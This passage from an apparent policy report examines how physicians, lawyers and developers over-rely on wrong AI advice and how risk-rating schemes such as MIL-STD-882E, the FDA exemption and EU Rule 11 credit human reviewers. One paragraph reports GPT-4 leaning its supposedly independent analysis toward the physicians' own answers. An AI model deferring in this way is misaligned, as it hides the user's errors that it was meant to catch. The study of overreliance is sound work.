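| Written explanation from GPT-4V | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The last column gives the added error, which was largest with written explanations. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote these explanations for the other model's diagnoses. In one case, the other model had labeled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so the explanation sounded plausible to someone without medical training.

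Written explanations still gave the best average result, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the diagnosis with a confidence figure, because the AI was right in five cases out of six. Compared with that simpler format, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If m is the share of cases in which the AI is right, and these effects stay the same at other accuracies, written explanations improve the average only when

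4.8m > 6.5(1 − m), or m > 0.58

People responded to more than the quality of the reasons. When the AI was right, written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor still helped more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and that explanations from a language model made them more confident in their wrong answers.

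Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease in each photograph. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and wrong AI diagnoses barely changed it. The researchers conclude that expertise protected the physicians, but a physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have scored the same.

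The comparison with 320 medical students has a related problem. The researchers classified participants as deferential if they answered correctly only in cases where the AI was right. More students than physicians fit this description, but so would someone who ignored the AI and could diagnose only the cases it got right. Expertise may well help people catch wrong advice, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

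Step-by-step explanations worked best in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, but they may have reduced underreliance more than overreliance. Radiologists rejected 6% to 9% of correct diagnoses when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning, compared with 10% to 19% when it gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. There was no such difference in how often they rejected wrong diagnoses.

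When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4's advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. Radiologists were right 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with a list of five diagnoses and 90% with a single diagnosis. This comparison leaves out cases where the format changed GPT-4's answer, but it suggests that much of the original advantage came from better advice.

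Radiologists agreed with GPT-4's wrong first choices most often when it gave a list of five diagnoses. Its first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those seven the correct diagnosis was further down the list. The researchers suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so readers stop looking for other possibilities. That would not explain why radiologists passed over a correct diagnosis that was on the list.

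Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones. This is consistent with the experiment with the public.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The best evidence comes from outside the three professions. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested trainee teachers in China and analyzed data from 218 of them. The trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation, a second saw the recommendation first, and a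 third worked without AI. Half of the recommendations contained deliberate errors.

| | Own answer first | Recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, misleading recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading recommendation in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct answer, sound recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the recommendations were misleading, people who answered before seeing them did about as well as the group without AI, while those who saw them first did worse. Answering first seems to have prevented most of the added error. When the advice was sound, answering first did not clearly reduce accuracy, but the confidence interval runs from 40% lower odds of a correct answer to 13% higher, so it may have reduced accuracy substantially. The participants chose from fixed options, which makes it easier to commit to an answer than when writing a program or a brief.

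Xu and colleagues also randomized the order. Final accuracy differed by an estimated half a point among the public and two points among physicians, and neither difference was significant. Average accuracy across all cases is a poor test of whether people catch wrong advice, because the AI was right in most of them.

Among the public, showing the AI's diagnosis first raised the share of participants who deferred to it by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share rose by 19 points, but with 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, that is about four people.

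Accounts of this result vary in strength. The preprint's abstract states that seeing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when that answer was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer. The abstract of the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, reproduced on Stanford University's *All Publications*, states only that the order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people stay too close to the first answer they see.

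Answering before seeing the model's advice may also make some answers worse. In *From Tool to Teammate*, physicians who saw GPT-4's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Overall scores did not differ significantly. GPT-4 performed well on these cases, so some physicians who answered first may have kept their own answer when GPT-4's was better.

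GPT-4 had instructions to analyze each case independently, but it received the physician's answers along with the case, and in the chat transcripts its analysis appeared biased towards them. That would make it less likely to catch the physician's mistakes. Software could avoid this by sending the model the case without the answers.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which such steps reduced overreliance, but users often found the most effective ones frustrating. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that these steps may have made automation bias worse in some studies. A busy clinician could type anything into the first box to get to the AI's answer.

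### Telling users when the model is unsure

Xu told Columbia DBMI that a health AI should sometimes warn users not to rely heavily on its answer. Such warnings help only if they are more likely to appear on wrong answers than on correct ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and marks 30 as uncertain. If 14 of the marked answers are wrong, a user who checks only those can catch 14 errors. If the model marks answers at random, 30 checks will cover about six errors, and the user will have reason to doubt 24 correct answers. In both cases, some wrong answers carry no warning, and users may trust them more as a result.

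There is little direct evidence on how professionals respond when a language model expresses doubt about its own answers. The closest result is the gain from color-coded ratings in the follow-up to the Pakistani trial, but those ratings came from other models. Physicians also saw the ratings together with a benchmark score, so the trial cannot show which of the two helped.

A confidence figure offers limited protection against wrong advice. In the skin experiment, the public's accuracy fell by 14.6 points when they saw a wrong diagnosis with a confidence figure, although no group saw the diagnosis without the figure. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely among clinicians, but found no studies that tested this directly.

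### Training, reviews and penalties

Training is the common remedy with the weakest evidence. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians did much worse when given wrong advice, even though all of them had been trained. Because there was no untrained group, the trial cannot show whether training led physicians to accept fewer errors or to reject more good advice. To find out, researchers would have to randomize the training and give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice.

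The evidence for asking for secure code is better, although most of it concerns the code and not the person reviewing it. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) found that adding a paragraph of security requirements to the request reduced reported security problems by about a third across 400 AI-generated web applications. The added paragraph also led the tools to install more outside packages, which can contain flaws that do not appear in the generated code. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), a qualitative study of 21 people, found that explicit security instructions led participants who used AI assistants towards secure results.

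Asking Copilot to review code fixed some flaws in the Copilot experiment, but a person still has to act on the answer. One of the two developers who deliberately brought up security asked Copilot to review working OAuth code, received relevant recommendations and finished the task without applying them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert and still received code that accepted any certificate, which Copilot corrected only after the developer asked it to check again. These requests are unlikely to make people reject good code, because they change the advice instead of casting doubt on it.

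Automatic citation checks can find many errors, but false alarms may limit their use. If b is the share of citations that are wrong, s the share of errors the checker finds, and f the share of sound citations it flags, then

share of warnings that are right = bs ÷ [bs + (1 − b)f]

The GPT-5 agent tested by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson flagged 84% of wrong citations and, if each warning concerned one citation, about 40% of sound ones. In a brief with errors in only 2% of its citations, about 4% of the agent's warnings would be right, compared with about 16% for Claude Code. Lawyers might respond by deleting sound citations or by ignoring the warnings. The test did not involve lawyers, so it does not show which response is more common.

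Sanctions punish the person who should have checked for errors. The number of listed US decisions involving lawyers kept rising even as the largest penalties grew. There might have been even more errors without sanctions, so this does not prove that sanctions fail. The decisions also leave out lawyers who stopped using AI for fear of a penalty and so lost its good advice too. Florida's verification rule could allow a better test, since researchers could compare filings there before and after May 2026 with filings in states that made no change. They would have to check a random sample of citations themselves instead of counting sanctions.

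## Risk ratings for software that only advises

Regulators and safety engineers use risk ratings to decide how much evidence software needs before people rely on it. Several schemes require less evidence when a person can reject the software's output. They account for that person in different ways, but none of the four described here bases its rating on how often users catch wrong advice.

### The US defense standard

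The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how military programs must find and reduce hazards. Engineers normally rate a hazard by combining the severity of a possible accident with its probability. Past data seldom show how likely a particular software function is to fail, so for software, engineers replace probability with a software control category, which grades how much control the software has over the hazard.

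| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no assured way for anyone to step in safely |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information that requires an operator to take a predetermined action immediately |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard |
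| 4 | Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not require the operator to act |
| 5 | No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety-related information |

The severity of the worst outcome ranges from catastrophic, which includes any death, to negligible, which includes an injury that causes no lost working days. Category and severity together determine a software criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

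| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigor, meaning the analysis and testing that the program must carry out:

- Index 1: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing
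- Index 2: the same, without the analysis of code
- Index 3: analysis of the requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing
- Index 4: safety testing only
- Index 5: no safety-specific work

A program that leaves out index 1 tasks must record the software's contribution to risk as high. Its manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. For indexes 2, 3 and 4, the recorded risk is serious, medium and low, respectively.

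### How the same information can get three ratings

Suppose a screen shows the pressure in a fuel tank that could explode and kill someone. The screen's rating depends on how the operator uses the reading and what else protects the tank. If the operator must open a valve as soon as the reading turns red, and a frozen screen would allow an explosion, the display belongs in category 2, with a criticality index of 1. If the tank also has several independent alarms and relief valves, the display could belong in category 3, with an index of 2. If the tank stays safe whatever the operator does, and the reading only helps plan maintenance, the display belongs in category 4, with an index of 3.

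Advice from a language model fits these definitions poorly. Category 2 assumes that the operator knows in advance what to do, but a physician reading a list of possible diagnoses has to decide. Category 3 requires several independent safeguards, and the physician is only one. Category 4 excludes situations in which someone must act to prevent an accident. Engineers would have to choose the closest match and could reasonably disagree. An AI agent that acts without approval is easier to classify because it is no longer advising, so it belongs in category 1 or 2.

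The human reviewer can affect only the control category in the matrix, not the severity. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) explains that engineers must use the unmitigated severity, so they cannot treat a death as a minor outcome just because someone will probably catch the error.

Programs that use AI have a strong reason to seek that credit. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) write in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that category 3 is the lowest-risk category available to software that supplies safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard. In category 1 or 2, the same software would require code analysis, which they think is probably impossible for machine learning. They therefore recommend reducing the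 software's autonomy and documenting whether a person in the loop can provide "checks and balances". This is sensible if the person does catch errors, but a program could also describe an ineffective reviewer as a check to avoid code analysis it cannot do.

The standard may change. The tables above come from the 2012 text, but GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an amended version from September 2023 as current. According to 2023 conference slides from NDIA, a US defense industry association, the standard had no guidance on machine learning and was under revision. By 2024, according to later NDIA slides, a working group was considering whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt standards from outside government.

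### The device regulators' grid

Medical regulators similarly consider how strongly software influences a decision. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a grid that combines this influence with the seriousness of the patient's condition. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refers developers to the grid in its guidance.

The grid has three levels of influence. Software "informs" if it sets out options or gathers information without triggering action soon. It "drives" if it aids a diagnosis or guides the next test or treatment. It "treats or diagnoses" if people use its output to act immediately or soon. A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or serious lasting harm.

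| Patient's situation | Informs | Drives | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

Category IV has the greatest potential impact. The grid accounts for how much influence advice has more clearly than the defense standard does. However, the developer chooses the column by describing what the software is for. If a list is meant only to inform physicians but they accept it without further thought, it has the effect of a diagnosis, even though the developer's description has not changed.

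### The US test of independent review

US law takes a different approach, exempting some advisory software from regulation as a medical device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a webinar presentation, trace this exemption to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software qualifies if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, or patterns or signals such as a continuous heart trace.
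2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Of these legal tests, the fourth criterion is the most relevant to overreliance. In its current guidance, from January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the information the software needs, and explain in plain language how they built and validated it. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient and which data are missing.

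These conditions exclude some software that seems only to give advice. One of the agency's examples ranks approved treatments for depression by analyzing a database of clinical studies. It still counts as a device because the physician cannot see the full study reports or tell which studies best match the patient. A chatbot that gives a confident answer without usable sources could fail the conditions for the same reason.

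The FDA also states that automation bias increases when people lack time to consider other information, so software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion. For example, under the guidance, software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events can avoid active oversight, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

The guidance supports its claim about urgency with one conference paper from 2004. The chatbot trials described earlier did not vary the time available, so they did not test this claim. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

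The 2026 guidance also relaxed the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This may suit straightforward cases, but a physician who sees a single wrong diagnosis has to think of the alternatives without help.

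The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to let a physician do, not how often physicians review the basis for a recommendation or whether they find errors when they do. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to evaluate whether their software meets the criterion, but it does not specify a test with wrong recommendations. In the dermatology study of CORA, physicians could read the cited passages and still often abandoned a right answer when a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong one. The opportunity to review advice is therefore weak evidence that physicians will catch its errors.

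### The European rule

The EU medical device regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with the strictest requirements for class III. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

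Read literally, the rule rates software by the harm that the decision could cause, even if a physician can reject the advice. MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), written by a group of EU member state representatives, offers a more flexible reading but is not legally binding. RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR IVDR new guidance* explains that the group considers both the patient's condition and how significant the information is to the decision, in line with the international grid.

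An annex to the guidance, as first issued in 2019, translates the grid into EU classes. For critical situations, it puts software that informs in class IIa, software that drives in class IIb, and software that treats or diagnoses in class III. Read literally, the rule could put all three in class III, because a wrong decision in a critical situation may cause death.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Rule 11. Most medical software is currently in class IIa, so a notified body, an independent organization that assesses devices, must review it before sale. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), the proposal would allow more software into class I, which does not require this review, and put software used in "serious" or "critical" situations in the higher classes.

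Lawyers disagree about how much the proposal would change. Gleiss Lutz reads it as making class I the default, with exceptions. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* expects almost all medical software to stay in class IIa or higher. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, a position paper from the medical technology industry, objects that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" remain too open to interpretation. If experts cannot agree on what these terms mean, similar products could receive different ratings because their makers describe them differently.

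### A chatbot for a life-threatening condition

Suppose a company sells hospitals a chatbot for diagnosing chest pain and breathlessness. A physician enters a patient's symptoms, vital signs and blood test results, and the chatbot returns a ranked list of diagnoses with reasons. One possible cause is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill within hours. In the worst case, the chatbot omits the clot, and the physician sends the patient home with antibiotics for a chest infection.

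MIL-STD-882E does not govern ordinary hospital software, but its categories can illustrate the problem. The hazard is catastrophic because the patient could die. The company might argue for category 4, because the physician would examine the patient anyway and the chatbot only influences the decision. That gives an index of 3. But category 4 is a doubtful fit, because someone must order a scan to save the patient.

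Category 3, with an index of 2, would be more defensible if the hospital had several independent safeguards, such as a separate checklist that nurses apply to every patient with these symptoms and a review by a senior physician who hasn't seen the chatbot's answer. If there are no such safeguards and the physician is assumed to follow the chatbot, the closest match is category 2. The index then becomes 1, and the program must also analyze the design and code.

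The situation counts as critical on the international grid. A simple list of possibilities would inform the physician and fall in category II. A ranked list that guides the next test more plausibly drives the decision, which puts it in category III. If the physician is assumed to adopt the first diagnosis and act on it, the chatbot in effect diagnoses the patient, and category IV fits better. For the same three assumptions, the EU guidance gives classes IIa, IIb and III respectively.

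The US result depends on where the physician uses the chatbot. In an emergency department, the decision is probably time-critical, so the chatbot is a device. The FDA gives similar examples of devices, including software that analyzes patient information to detect stroke or sepsis and alert a clinician. For a patient whose breathlessness has developed over months, the same chatbot might meet all four criteria and not be regulated as a device.

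| Scheme | If the physician counts as a check | If the physician is assumed to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Index 3, or index 2 with several independent safeguards | Index 1 |
| International grid | Category II or III | Category IV |
| US exemption | Exempt if not urgent and the basis is open to review | Device |
| EU guidance on Rule 11 | Class IIa or IIb | Class III |
| EU Rule 11, read literally | Class III | Class III |

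The last column is hypothetical and does not describe a current legal requirement. Evidence that physicians often follow wrong advice would not automatically disqualify software from the US exemption, because the exemption depends on what the software is intended to enable. The table shows how much of the lower rating depends on the physician. Only the literal European rule gives the same result either way.

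### The argument for higher ratings

Experiments provide the main argument that risk ratings should not be based on the assumption that people will reject bad advice just because they can. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, trained physicians were free to ignore a chatbot but still did much worse when half of its advice was wrong. Physicians using CORA sometimes replaced their own right answers with its wrong ones.

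The defense standard's order of preference for reducing risk supports this argument. Engineers must first try to remove a hazard through design, then reduce it through design changes, then add protective features, and then add warning devices. Procedures and training come last, and the Department of Defense advises against relying on them alone for hazards with catastrophic or critical consequences. The standard does not cover chatbot advice, but telling a physician to review a chatbot's answer is a procedure, so by the same reasoning that review should not be the only protection against a fatal misdiagnosis.

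A reviewer also adds less protection if they tend to make the same mistakes as the software. Physicians in the Madrid experiment often did, even when they could not see the software's answer. A rating that gives credit for human review should account for this overlap, as the framework by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu does.

Another reason for caution, which these studies did not test, is that a widely used model may repeat the same mistake in thousands of hospitals, while a physician who makes an unusual mistake harms only their own patients. Even if each physician catches most of the model's errors, many could still get through. This is a reason to base risk ratings on the number of uses as well as the effect of a single use.

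### Replies to the argument

People reject much of the advice they receive, including good advice. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts, and physicians usually kept a correct answer when CORA contradicted it. Rating software as though everyone obeys it would therefore exaggerate the harm. These rejections are only partly reassuring, because they protect patients only when the advice is wrong.

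Some people would also have made the same mistake without the software. Most of the physicians who were wrong after seeing a wrong answer from CORA had already been wrong before seeing it, so counting all their errors against the software would overstate its effect more than threefold. This is a good reason to use added error, though the mistakes physicians would have made anyway still matter when judging whether physicians are an effective safeguard.

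The most important objection to a higher rating is that advice can improve average accuracy despite its errors. CORA's advice did, so withholding it from physicians could cause more wrong answers than allowing it. Whether the objection holds depends on what the rating does. The Department of Defense notes that its criticality matrix does not assess risk. The matrix sets how much work is needed to assess the software, and a beneficial tool may still need careful assessment. In medicine, however, a higher rating can keep a product off the market until the company completes an outside review.

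Regulators have taken that cost into account. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the January guidance as part of an effort to get digital health products, especially those using AI, into use faster. RAPS reports that Alkhayat, a speaker from the European Commission, said the proposed changes in Europe were meant to align the classes with clinical risk and avoid unnecessary increases.

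Much heavier requirements for selling specialized medical assistants could also have the unintended effect of pushing physicians toward general chatbots that make no medical claims, because both the US and EU rules depend on the purpose that a company gives its product. These chatbots provide less information about their sources. Physicians in the 2024 diagnosis trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so this is a realistic alternative, but no study described here measures how regulation affects the choice.

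These replies are persuasive reasons not to give all advisory software the highest rating, but they do not justify a lower rating for software whose users have never been tested for their ability to catch its errors. A developer's claim that physicians will catch the software's errors is a claim about behavior, which an experiment can check.

### Rating software by what its users do

In fault trees, which diagram how separate failures combine into an accident, safety engineers traditionally set the probability of a software error to 1 unless analysis supports a lower figure, according to NDIA slides. A regulator could treat human review the same way, assuming that users follow wrong advice until the developer shows otherwise, and then lowering the risk rating according to the result. None of the four schemes currently works like this, and the idea is an inference from the evidence rather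 than an existing proposal.

The test would recruit the software's intended users and deliberately insert errors into some of the advice. Physicians would assess some cases without advice, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice. The experimenters would assign cases at random so that each case appears in all three conditions but no physician sees the same case twice. The test would measure how much wrong advice increases errors and how much correct advice helps.

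Several details would affect the result:

- The wrong advice should come from mistakes the software has really made, chosen by someone other than the developer. Invented errors could be too obvious or too subtle.
- Most of the advice should be right, as it would be in practice.
- Physicians should have about as much time as they would have at work. This matters especially for an emergency tool.
- The results should be reported separately for life-threatening conditions, since good performance on minor complaints could hide a dangerous weakness.

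For such a test to estimate the added error to within 10 percentage points either way, researchers would need about 190 answers given with wrong advice and 190 given without any advice, if around half of the answers are wrong. Forty-eight physicians could provide these if each assessed four cases with wrong advice and four without advice, plus others with right advice. The real number would be somewhat higher, because answers from the same physician tend to be similar. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians and finished their trial in about three months, so a company with a serious medical product could probably run such a test.

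The test result would become outdated when the model changes, because a new model makes different errors and its explanations may be more convincing. Users may also become less careful after months of good advice, which a single session cannot detect. A regulator could require a new test after a major change to the software and use records from real cases to look for changes in users' behavior. People may check advice more carefully when they know researchers are watching, so the test would probably underestimate overreliance.

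### Harm per 1,000 uses

The added error alone does not determine the risk. It has to be combined with how often the model is wrong, whether someone later catches the mistake, and how much damage an uncaught mistake does:

added serious harms per 1,000 uses = 1,000 × e × a × (1 − s) × h

Here e is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, a is the added error on those cases, s is the share of the resulting mistakes that later checks catch, and h is the chance that an uncaught mistake causes serious harm.

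Suppose the chest pain chatbot had the same error rate and effect on physicians as CORA. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of cases, and the added error was 18.5 points. The other two figures are invented for illustration. Assume that later checks, such as a second physician or a follow-up call, catch half of the mistakes, and that one in ten of the rest causes serious harm. Then

1,000 × 0.125 × 0.185 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 1.2

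The chatbot would give 125 wrong answers, which would lead physicians to make about 23 extra mistakes. About 12 of these would remain after later checks, and about one patient would suffer serious harm. The table shows how these estimates change under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Model errors | Extra mistakes by physicians | Left after later checks | Added serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
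| CORA's figures | 125 | 23 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Physicians always follow the chatbot | 125 | 65 | 33 | 3.3 |
| Later checks catch only 10% | 125 | 23 | 21 | 2.1 |
| Model is wrong in 5% of cases | 50 | 9 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Model is wrong in 5% of cases, and added error rises to 40 points | 50 | 20 | 10 | 1.0 |

Assuming that physicians always follow the chatbot nearly triples the estimated harm. The increase is limited because physicians would have been wrong in 48% of these cases anyway, so following the chatbot could add at most 52 percentage points of error. The last two rows show that most of the reduction in harm from a better model can disappear if people trust it more and check it less.

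The value for s also needs evidence, because a second physician who reads the first one's diagnosis, or asks the same chatbot, may repeat the mistake.

The formula leaves out the benefits. When CORA was right, it reduced physicians' error rate by 16.1 percentage points. Per 1,000 uses, that prevents about 141 mistakes, compared with the 23 it adds. Under the same assumptions about later checks and harm, CORA would prevent about seven serious harms and cause about one. For a hospital that would use it 1,000 times a month, each month of delay would mean about six more serious harms.

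This favorable result assumes that the mistakes the chatbot adds are as dangerous, and as easy to catch later, as the ones it prevents. The benefit would disappear if the added mistakes were about six times as harmful. That could happen if the chatbot mostly helped with mild infections but sometimes talked physicians out of suspecting a blood clot. CORA's figures come from multiple-choice questions about skin disease, so they cannot show whether the benefit would hold for chest pain.

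A regulator could use the net effect to help decide whether hospitals should have the tool at all, and the added harm to decide how much protection to require around it. For this chatbot, allowing its use but requiring an independent check before a physician rules out an embolism might be better than banning it or trusting the physician to notice every omission. To set the limits, the regulator would also have to judge how much harm is acceptable, which no experiment can determine.
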